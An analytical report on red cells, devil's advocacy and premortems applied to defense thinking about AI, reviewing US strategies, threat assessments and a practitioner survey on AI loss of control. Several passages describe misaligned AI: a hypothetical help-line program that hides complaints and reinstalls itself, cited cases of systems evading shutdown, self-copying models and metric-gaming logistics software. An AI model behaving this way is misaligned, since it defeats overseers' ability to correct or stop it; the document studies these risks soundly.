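# Red cells, devil's advocates and premortems on the future of AI in defense

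## What contrarian exercises are and which AI assumptions they attack

A contrarian exercise is an institution's organized attempt to attack its own thinking. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run these exercises on estimates, war plans and strategies, ideally before anyone acts on them. The four common forms are the red cell, the devil's advocate, the premortem and adversary role-play, which practitioners collectively call "red teaming" or "alternative analysis". The oldest is the devil's advocate, a post that Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021).

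The case for contrarian exercises is that people who share training, sources and a boss also tend to share mistakes. The *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's red-teaming school, opens with a hypothetical planning meeting in which everybody guesses what the leader wants, the junior person who may have spotted the flaw keeps quiet, and the plan fails. On 4 October 1973, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, a joint report by the US intelligence agencies rated a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely in the immediate future (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*).

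Defense planners now share views about advanced AI too, and some people have begun to use the same techniques to challenge them. These contrarian exercises test what people believe, unlike the confusingly similar-sounding technical red-teaming, in which testers probe an AI model for faults.

### The four techniques

A red cell is a small group, standing or temporary, with orders to challenge its organization's accepted analysis or to think as the organization's opponent. The CIA has a standing red cell, which its director George Tenet set up the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly with the agency's own analysts. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes its work as challenging assumptions, offering other perspectives and imagining unusual scenarios. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, a former member remembers Tenet asking for things that no other analyst was telling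 him. A red cell therefore produces a rival reading of the evidence or a scenario, and nobody has to think it the most likely one. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term more narrowly, for a group that adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or other key player, and calls the group that challenges plans a red *team*.

A devil's advocate is a person or group assigned to argue against the favored view, whether or not they believe the counter-argument. They work from a finished plan or a draft estimate. In the British procedure, the advocate argues that the plan will fail and explains why, producing a list of weak points that the planners must answer. The advocate is preferably someone who had little part in writing the plan. Intelligence agencies can also put the counter-argument in writing. Marchio describes a January 1974 proposal by General Daniel Graham, a senior US intelligence official,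 to attach such "artificial" dissent to estimates as an annex, clearly labeled as such.

The label matters because authentic dissent, in which someone really holds the minority view, is different. Some officials Graham's staff consulted that year complained that role-playing pushes the advocate toward ever more extreme positions, since everyone in the room knows it is an act. The UK Ministry of Defence worries that planners who only pay lip service to the exercise will become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

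In a premortem, a team is told that its plan has already failed and must explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which the team is asked what might go wrong rather than what *did* go wrong. In the British version, the team assumes a spectacular failure and defines what it looks like. It then names the immediate causes, usually between two and six, and works backwards from each, event by event, until it reaches a decision that the planners control. The result is a set of root causes with a remedy for each. The definition of failure strongly affects which causes the team finds. A team that defines failure as "the rival fielded the system first" will trace it back to slow procurement and may never consider an AI system that nobody can switch off.

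In adversary role-play, people play the opponent and make its decisions. This often takes place in a wargame or a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion where players in assigned roles respond to a scenario in stages. The players need expert knowledge of the opponent beforehand. The UK Ministry of Defence advises keeping them apart from their own side's planners so that they don't learn secrets a real enemy wouldn't know. They work out the opponent's attitude from its circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, then write its plans or respond to the home side's moves.

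The main benefit is a check on mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons and values things as one's own side does. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew that Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan would not risk attacking. But the method assumes that the opponent has a psychology. The British checklist of things to know about an adversary includes its need for recognition and its national attitude to hierarchy, and very little of this applies to software.

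### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, the manager of a telephone help line might instruct software to reduce the average waiting time, and the software might do so by hanging up on anyone who has waited more than a minute. The average would fall, but those callers would never get through.

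That is a nuisance, but the manager can still switch the software off once she notices. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The help line would reach that point if the software also hid the complaints from her and reinstalled itself after she deleted it. It could do this without resenting her. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the usual argument, which Bengio and colleagues have made at length, that self-preservation is a useful step toward almost any goal, because a system cannot shorten waiting times while it is off. Skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would make a misaligned system harder to contain.

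A system can be misaligned while people still control it, as the help line was on its first day. People can also lose control of a system that has no wrong goal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) count malfunctions as a second possible trigger for loss of control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats misalignment as one of several routes to it.

Whether the help line qualifies depends on the definition. It would under a US Senate bill of September 2025, quoted by Stix and colleagues, which counts any system that pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is.

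Stix and colleagues found that US defense publications already use "loss of control" for an enemy taking over a weapon, for stolen information and for mishaps in air combat. A Pentagon document that uses the phrase may therefore contain nothing about AI that resists correction.

### Five assumptions about AI

The UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff to find a plan's assumptions by marking the stated ones, then looking for the implicit ones, which words like "typically" and "generally" can signal. Staff then ask how valid each assumption is and what happens if it is false. Five assumptions are common in defense thinking about AI, and some of the clearest statements of them are American, from 2026.

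The most basic assumption is that a rival state is the main danger. The Department of War (2026), the renamed US Department of Defense, adopts this state-rivalry framing, which treats AI mainly as a contest between governments, in the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which America must build on its lead over its adversaries. A contrarian would argue that an AI system could itself become a danger to every government at once, including the one that built it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) might become an independent actor on the world stage.

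Seeing AI as a race makes it easy to conclude that slow adoption is worse than faulty systems. Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War does not define "alignment" there, and the word could refer to the goals of AI systems or just to agreement among offices. Its attitude to testing is clearer, since Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department now treats barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

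A contrarian would reply that fielding a system everywhere within weeks also spreads its faults everywhere, which would greatly help an enemy. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* makes a related criticism, that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is somewhat overstated, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact".

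The third assumption is that AI will remain a tool that obeys its owner. It is the hardest to see, because official documents do discuss control. According to Nguyen, in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires AI to be steerable to the commander's intent and "controllable when it drifts", so the government expects drift. But the dispute behind the memorandum was over whether the Pentagon or the AI company Anthropic would set the limits on a deployed system, and both sides assume that someone will be able to set them. A contrarian would argue that a capable enough system might evade both. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, already list documented cases of AI systems getting around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task.

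Another assumption is that whoever leads in AI will control the result. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarizes a Harvard debate with assigned sides, in which students defending this view argued that falling behind is the gravest risk and moving first is the best deterrent. A contrarian would answer that the leader will just be the first to face the problem of controlling these systems, with the least experience to draw on. This view also depends on the assumption that AI systems are obedient tools. If the most advanced systems do not reliably obey, building them first does not ensure control of the result.

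Last, planners assume that if something goes badly wrong, officials will have time to meet, study it and respond at their usual pace, even though Hegseth is famously impatient with procedure when it comes to adopting AI. A contrarian would argue that officials have to prepare the response beforehand. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million top programmers, available at the touch of a button, and urged the government to prepare for contingencies including loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, however, expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time for warnings, provided that somebody is watching for them.

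An exercise can attack one of these assumptions without addressing the others. The opposing team at Harvard raised real objections to the strategy. It argued that speed does not by itself produce security, doubted that energy supplies would keep up, and warned that AI spreads knowledge useful for making weapons. But the Belfer Center account does not record anyone suggesting that the AI might stop obeying.

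### When an exercise has surfaced something

An exercise does not deserve credit for every danger in its final report, because its designers supplied some of them. An inject is an event or fact that the designers write into an exercise and the players must deal with. An unprompted finding is a threat or argument that participants raised without the designers supplying it. Credit also depends on whether the idea was new or had already appeared in mainstream documents, such as government strategies, testimony to legislators and reports from established policy institutes.

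| | Already in mainstream documents | New |
|---|---|---|
| Inject | Surfaced in the weaker sense, if officials had neglected it | The designers' idea; the exercise only delivered it |
| Unprompted finding | Surfaced in the weaker sense, if officials had neglected it | Surfaced in the strong sense |

An exercise can be useful even if it only draws attention to a known danger. Officials can neglect a danger for years despite published papers about it, and an afternoon spent dealing with it may get them to take it seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran two tabletop exercises that contained the elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that these exposed a gap in knowledge about the consequences. Since the designers had supplied the incident, the exercises could not show that participants would have thought of it themselves.

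Applying the test properly requires both the designers' script and the final report. When only the report is public, outsiders cannot tell whether an impressive finding credited to a participant was an inject, meaning material the designers wrote into the exercise. Novelty is also easier to refute than to establish. One earlier document containing the idea is enough to refute it, but finding none doesn't establish it, because the idea might appear in a classified paper.

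Suppose a defense ministry holds a one-day tabletop exercise in the autumn of 2026 about a crisis with a neighboring country. At noon the designers announce that fuel for two bases has gone missing. They want to test attribution, which means working out who or what caused an attack, and their script blames the neighbor's hackers. The officer playing the head of logistics says there was no attack. She says the ministry's own planning software is scored on how many depots report full tanks, so it has been sending fuel to whichever depots are about to report.

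The organizers scripted the missing fuel, but she came up with her explanation unprompted. The finding is not new, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had listed the competent pursuit of unintended objectives as a warning sign that February. If the officials present had ignored that warning and now order an audit of the software, the exercise has surfaced the danger in the weaker sense.

She then argues that the neighbor bought its software from the same supplier. Depots near the border report most often, she says, so both systems are moving fuel toward the border, and each ministry is reading the other's deliveries as preparation for war. If a search of earlier documents finds no similar argument, her finding is unprompted and new, and it counts in the strong sense. She would get much less credit for the same speech if the designers had given her a card that morning with both systems' scoring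 rules and the supplier's name.

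## What mainstream defense analysis already said about losing control of AI

Showing that an exercise uncovered a danger the defense establishment had missed requires knowing what the establishment had already published. Authors can mention loss of control by naming it as a danger, or analyze it by explaining how it might happen or what to do about it. RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, had done both by the end of July 2025. In March 2026, the US intelligence agencies mentioned it without analyzing it.

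### January to July 2025

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, is about beating China to AGI. Its six pages call for several crash programs modeled on the Manhattan Project and an AGI computing cluster on a military base, with a general in charge. The memo also recommends giving the president ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. Such tools would be useful if an American system escaped, but the memo's examples are weapons that rival nations might use against Americans. Its defensive measures mostly concern human actions (theft, sabotage, export and proliferation). The word "controllable" occurs once, in a description of what a research institute in Beijing is trying to build.

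RAND published a broader list of five problems the following month, and Mitre presented it to the Senate in March. AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a devastating first cyberattack. It might shift the military balance more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. It might help amateurs build dangerous weapons. The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency, which Mitre illustrated with an AGI that uses its programming skills to "break out of the box" and act across the internet. RAND also built an exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which the AI itself is the threat. The fifth problem is that the race for AGI could cause a conflict.

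Mitre spent two sentences on the fourth problem and gave no probability for it. He named China once, in a list of contingencies the government should plan for, where "the Chinese get ahead" came right after loss of control. Three of the five problems are mainly about competition between states, but the senators who listened also heard that an AI might act on its own.

The intelligence agencies' annual report to Congress that month was very different. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), from ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies, sorts threats by perpetrator. It has four pages on traffickers, terrorists and other criminals, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in turn. The China chapter describes AI as a tool Beijing uses. ODNI judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power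 by 2030, and that its army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. The chapter doesn't mention AI escaping anyone's control, and the report's layout would have made that hard to include because there is no chapter for dangers without a human perpetrator.

RAND returned to the subject on 30 July with *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a 61-page report on a danger that Mitre had covered in two sentences. The report defines loss of control as human oversight failing to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

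Somani and colleagues' main finding is that governments and companies have not agreed on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to trust, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Tests before release may mislead, because a model can behave differently once people start using it. Containment may then fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on one definition of loss of control, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also ask governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to protect whistleblowers. The published summary names no rival state.

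### The steering committee and the Pentagon's strategy

Congress then required the Pentagon to set up a committee to discuss these issues. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators on the annual defense policy bill wanted a panel of senior leaders to study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The bill became law on 18 December 2025. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, the secretary of defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, and analyze AI risks and adversaries' progress.

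Summaries of those duties differ on whether they include loss of control. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the committee, lists a duty to map the threat from "adversarial advanced AI use", which means hostile people using AI. A separate bill for a similar committee, introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2025, also called for an analysis of adversarial use and ways to defend against it. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, describe the committee's job as setting policy for the evaluation, governance and risk mitigation of advanced AI and AGI, which is broad enough to include systems that misbehave without an enemy's help.

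The committee's report would show which reading it chose. As of early December 2026, the report is not due until 31 January 2027, and it goes to the congressional defense committees, which do not have to publish it.

Three weeks after the law passed, Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy, which includes a sentence about accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment". The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", between a call to treat adoption rates as decisive and an order for his AI office to measure "deployment velocity". Elsewhere in the memo, he uses "align" and "aligned" only for agreement with policy, as when he tells the office to make existing guidance align with his directives. This is some evidence that by "imperfect alignment" he meant offices acting inconsistently with one another.

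*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, instead treats the sentence as a statement about AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives. That reading is natural because the memo is about putting AI models into service quickly, but Hegseth's text does not settle the question. Under either reading, he accepts a risk without describing it, and he does not mention loss of control. The memo's classified annexes might contain more.

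Hegseth does not name China either. He writes of "adversaries" and "the enemy", and gives them as his reason for hurrying. He also orders a budget review of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. This gives officers who want to keep their funding a reason to use AI in their exercises, but no particular reason to rehearse what happens when it fails.

### The agencies' 2026 assessment

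The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section, about a page long, in its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026. Two sentences in the section concern control. In the first, the Intelligence Community calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. In the second, it calls for "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before militaries and intelligence agencies deploy AI broadly.

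Both sentences give advice about control, without a likelihood or an account of how control might fail. Elsewhere, the agencies forecast that the number of missiles that threaten the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they mark many other judgments with "probably" or "almost certainly". They also assess China as the most capable competitor in AI and as a country that aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

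Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, went a little further. As director of national intelligence, she told senators on 18 March that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", but she did not elaborate. In her warning, the machine itself does the harm, unlike in ODNI's China chapter a year earlier.

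Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of assessments and finds AI far more prominent in the latest, though more as a force that shapes other threats than as an actor. Defense One read the line about autonomy as a warning about warfare. That reading is also plausible, which shows how little the agencies committed themselves to. AI-driven election interference and disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024, had almost vanished from the assessment by 2026, after the Trump administration dismantled government efforts against misinformation. A danger's absence from the assessment may therefore reflect politics as well as evidence.

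Six days after Gabbard spoke, CNAS published the kind of analysis that the agencies had left out. It starts by distinguishing unreliable systems from misaligned ones. Greater capability generally helps an unreliable system, but it may only make a misaligned one better at doing the wrong thing. For example, a more capable targeting system that had learned to pick the wrong targets would find more of them.

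Testing may not reveal that an AI system has learned the wrong goal. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Until then, both goals had produced the same behavior.

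CNAS argues that war makes such failures more likely, because combat is full of situations that nobody trained for and enemies try to create more of them. Military users also need behavior that AI companies train their models to avoid. They want a system that will deceive enemies and keep secrets from people without clearance, but never deceive its own commanders. In the most serious case, a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there independently, and its operators lose most of their ways to change it or shut it down. Even so, CNAS accepts that China is a serious competitor and calls the urgency of recent US policy "appropriate".

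| Date | Source | Loss of control | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | Absent | The subject of the memo |
| February–March 2025 | Mitre, for RAND | Mentioned, as one problem of five | Central to three of the five problems |
| March 2025 | ODNI | Absent from the China chapter, where AI is a tool of Beijing | Most of the assessment |
| July 2025 | Somani and colleagues, for RAND | Analyzed | None named in the summary |
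| January 2026 | Department of War | Absent, unless "imperfect alignment" counts | Unnamed, but the reason for speed |
| March 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Mentioned, in two sentences | China leads the competition in AI; Russia, Iran and North Korea feature elsewhere |
| March 2026 | CNAS | Analyzed | China, as grounds for urgency |

Players in a 2026 exercise therefore said nothing new if they concluded only that AI might slip out of human control. A new conclusion would have had to be more specific, such as a way this could happen or a consequence that nobody had written about.

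### What practitioners said in confidence

Many people revise an official document before it is published, and those who write it may have private worries that never reach the final draft. The best public evidence of such worries is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Former under secretaries and retired generals were among them. The researchers promised all respondents confidentiality.

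The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in it. It also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, so it has a stake in the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

The sample is a bigger problem than the funder. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, offering $150 for completing the survey, and 111 people did so. About 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may contain too many people who think AI is important. All the respondents were based in the United States. The researchers did not shuffle the answer options, and 16 people answered in an interview,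 where they may have felt some pressure to give a respectable reply. The percentages can't be generalized to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

When asked for the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 percent. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in the AI systems themselves, at 39 percent each.

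The respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 percent. Answers clustered toward both ends of that range, so few were near the median.

The wording that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report doesn't specify how long the AI would be out of control or how much damage it would do. Most respondents cannot have been picturing the end of the world, because only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. In written comments, several described officials gradually losing track of what they have handed over to AI and which human skills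 have weakened.

People presenting the survey have sometimes made it sound more alarming than it is. The median estimate of the chance that AI will slip out of human control within a decade was 33 percent, so at least half of the respondents put it at no more than one in three. Yet Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili at the launch event describing them as "very confident" that it will happen.

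The survey's foreword, by the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive Philip Reiner, has a similar problem. They write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. About nine of the 34 put the risk and their acceptable level in the same range. Many others declined to name an acceptable risk, and 24 percent of those asked said they were too uncertain to do so.

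The survey closed just before the public learned that AI agents had intruded into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that news did not raise the estimates.

### Private estimates and official priorities

A median estimate of one in three seems very odd beside a threat assessment that gives the subject two sentences. Shanahan and Reiner think the community has reached the right conclusion but failed to act on it. More ordinary explanations account for some of the gap.

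The agencies say their assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year", while the survey asked about the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 33 percent chance over ten years would be about 4 percent a year, and people who expect more capable systems later would put the first year's risk lower still. The shorter period is only a partial excuse, because in the same assessment the agencies look ahead to 2035 for missiles and to 2030 for China's AI ambitions.

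The respondents may also be different people from those who write the assessments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call them "the very people who write threat assessments and policies", but only about a fifth of those with government experience had worked in an intelligence agency. Nobody outside the project can tell whether any of them worked on the 2026 assessment. Its drafters might simply be less worried than the respondents.

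The respondents largely agree with the government on priorities. When asked about AI in general, far more of them chose misuse by adversaries as a leading threat than chose humans ceding agency. When asked about AI inside the armed forces, however, they ranked problems of control above rivals. Their top concern was AI making operations too fast for human commanders to keep up with, followed by lethal systems that act without human authorization. Adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

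The clearest gap is in preparation, and it can be alarming even to someone who thinks loss of control is fairly unlikely. Somani and colleagues found no threshold for an emergency response, and a year later survey respondents described a similar gap, saying there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. They split evenly, 39 percent to 39 percent, on whether reliable warnings would precede an AGI-like system. Asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behavior, 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible, and 48 percent said it depends entirely on implementation.

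### Is the focus on rivals justified?

Analysts can study what rival governments have already done. In 2025, ODNI could point to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to American infrastructure for attacks in a crisis, and to fake news anchors that pro-China accounts had generated with AI. An intelligence agency with a limited number of analysts has good reason to assign them to an opponent with known aims and a record of hostile acts.

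China is also a close rival. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Stanford index that puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. A country that falls behind loses much of its influence over how carefully others build the leading systems. In addition, American intelligence agencies mainly watch foreign targets, while many of the most advanced AI systems belong to American companies, so a failure at one of those companies is arguably not the agencies' responsibility.

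Some critics want the agencies to focus even more on rivals. The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 assessment for its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but complained that it hedged on their current cyber operations and on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

All this shows that rivals deserve a lot of attention, but not that they deserve nearly all of it. The strongest argument against the current balance is that a focus on rivals affects what governments do about AI as well as what they write. If the danger is a foreign government, the remedies are speed and secrecy. Secrecy doesn't correct a model that has learned the wrong objective, though good security might stop it from copying itself elsewhere. Speed makes matters worse if it cuts short the testing that might have exposed the fault. Mitre's fifth problem is that the race could also provoke the conflict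 it is supposed to prevent.

The two concerns need not compete for attention. CNAS argues, in terms that a believer in the race could accept, that work on control is part of winning. Until recently, poor performance was the main thing holding back military AI. As it improves, commanders will want to give it wider access to data, command systems and the internet, which they can do safely only if they trust it. A military that neglected alignment would then have powerful systems that it either didn't dare to use or used and regretted using. The argument is weaker if alignment takes many years, because one side could then gain a temporary lead by skipping it.

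A focus on rivals could also lead officials to blame the wrong culprit. CNAS notes that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like one that went wrong in training. People tend to blame a state when they can. In her published statement, Gabbard attributed an AI-assisted extortion campaign of August 2025 to "cyber actors" without naming a country, while Defense One's report of the same hearing called the operation "China-run", though she may have said more under questioning. If officials wrongly blamed China for the behavior of their own misaligned system, they would spend the first hours of the crisis planning retaliation against Beijing, and might well leave the system running to help.

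## Devil's advocacy: assigning someone to argue against the consensus

A ministry that fears it has become fixated on rivals can order one of its own officers to argue that it has. Devil's advocacy needs fewer resources than any other contrarian exercise, since it takes one person, the evidence already on file and perhaps a few days. Researchers have studied it for about fifty years, mostly with students and managers, and have found that it often works better than having no critic but helps less than a colleague who really disagrees.

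### The procedure

*Devil's Advocacy*, a summary of the technique as American intelligence uses it, recommends it for critical questions on which analysts strongly agree, especially if they have worked on those questions for a long time. The advocate starts by writing down the consensus, its main assumptions and the evidence for it. In 1973, for instance, the analysts who thought an Arab-Israeli war unlikely assumed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win.

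The advocate then picks one or two weak-looking assumptions, stated or unstated, and rechecks the evidence for doubtful reports, possible deception and large gaps. She needs no new evidence to build the strongest case she can for a different conclusion. For example, analysts in 1973 could explain Egyptian troop movements as an exercise, but an advocate would have argued that the same movements were preparation for an attack.

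Next, the devil's advocate presents her case to the people who hold the consensus, and they have to answer it. A ministry should insist on a written reply to each point, because a group that only has to listen can ignore her arguments. The group then decides whether to revise its judgment. It may become more confident in its view, find areas that need more work, or discover flaws serious enough to change the conclusion.

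*Devil's Advocacy* also suggests the technique for a manager who wants to reaffirm the group's confidence. That is a bad reason to use it, because the manager has already decided how the exercise should end.

Most devil's advocates serve for a single question. After the 1973 war, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a more permanent arrangement, but according to a CIA history the initiative failed.

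### Dialectical inquiry

Dialectical inquiry requires two complete plans. Planners list the assumptions behind the favored plan, reverse them, and write a second plan that would make sense if the reversed assumptions were true. Two sides debate the plans in front of the decision-makers, and the group builds its final plan on the assumptions that survive the debate. Cosier, a management researcher, considers the need for a second plan the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, and suggests that planners might get the same benefits without writing one.

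A defense strategy might assume that a rival state is the main danger and therefore field AI as fast as possible. A devil's advocate could simply show that nobody has tested the systems properly. In a dialectical inquiry, the other side would have to propose another strategy, perhaps one that treats the systems as the main danger, delays most of them for testing and shares accident reports with the rival. The minister then has a real alternative to choose. But debating two plans also makes it tempting to think that one of them must be right, when the rival and the systems could both be dangerous.

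Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion, in which groups of MBA students talked until they agreed. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than ordinary discussion did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, students in the ordinary discussion groups were more satisfied.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison among fast-rising middle managers. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, explained why dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy had an advantage. Groups using either method did significantly better than their average member, while groups that talked until they agreed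 did not, apparently because ordinary discussion left much of their members' knowledge unused.

Results from other experiments conflict on which method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, though the groups using it took longer to write their plans. The study had only 25 groups, which were further divided by how complex the members' thinking was, so a few unusual groups could have changed the result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) had business students and experienced managers play a business game, and dialectical inquiry left them best placed for the long term. They also liked it more than either alternative, unlike participants in earlier experiments.

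In a 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory results, Charles Schwenk found devil's advocacy more effective than giving decision-makers an expert's recommendation, but he found no such advantage for dialectical inquiry. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies since 1969 and found that the experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in real organizations support dialectical inquiry.

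The experiments mostly used students and had no real leader, whereas the field studies involved practicing managers and a boss. A defense ministry is more like the groups in the field studies in both respects. But a case study rarely shows what the same managers would have decided without the method, so it is weaker evidence that the method helped. Using either method probably helps a ministry more than choosing the better of the two.

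### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that nobody can fake dissent. She describes her two main experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer, in what looked like groups of four. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Participants chose how much compensation the victim should get, in steps of $75,000 up to more than $525,000, and all favored less than $150,000.

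Some participants then read messages from three people who agreed with them. For others, one of the three sincerely wanted a much larger sum. For a third group, that person made the same arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards everyone listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

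That left open whether the advocate's own opinion mattered, since participants didn't know it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate believed what she was arguing and that another believed the opposite, but they didn't know the third's views. All four typed the same scripted comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem.

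Participants who faced authentic dissent came up with more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three advocates made a significant difference, even the one who believed her own case and differed from the authentic dissenter only because the experimenter had asked her to argue it.

These experiments measured how widely people thought, not whether they made good decisions. The advocates also worked from a script and could not answer objections, though answering them is most of an advocate's job in a real meeting.

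Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, used groups that were closer to a real committee. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately favored the same option beforehand, and in others, one member had favored a different one. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at keeping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option.

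Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarizing their research on biased searches for information, report that an assigned advocate does reduce the bias, though less than real disagreement does. Their advocates did better than Nemeth's, perhaps because people in a live discussion can press a point.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing option. This tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One explanation is that the role makes disagreement respectable, so members who already have doubts find it easier to voice them.

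This suggests that a ministry should look for real dissenters before it appoints a devil's advocate. It would probably find some on AI, since the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed enormously about the chance of AI operating outside human control. A ministry could collect such estimates privately and invite the people with the highest and lowest to explain their reasoning. It should not call this devil's advocacy, because in Nemeth's experiment assigning someone the role was enough to remove the benefit of dissent.

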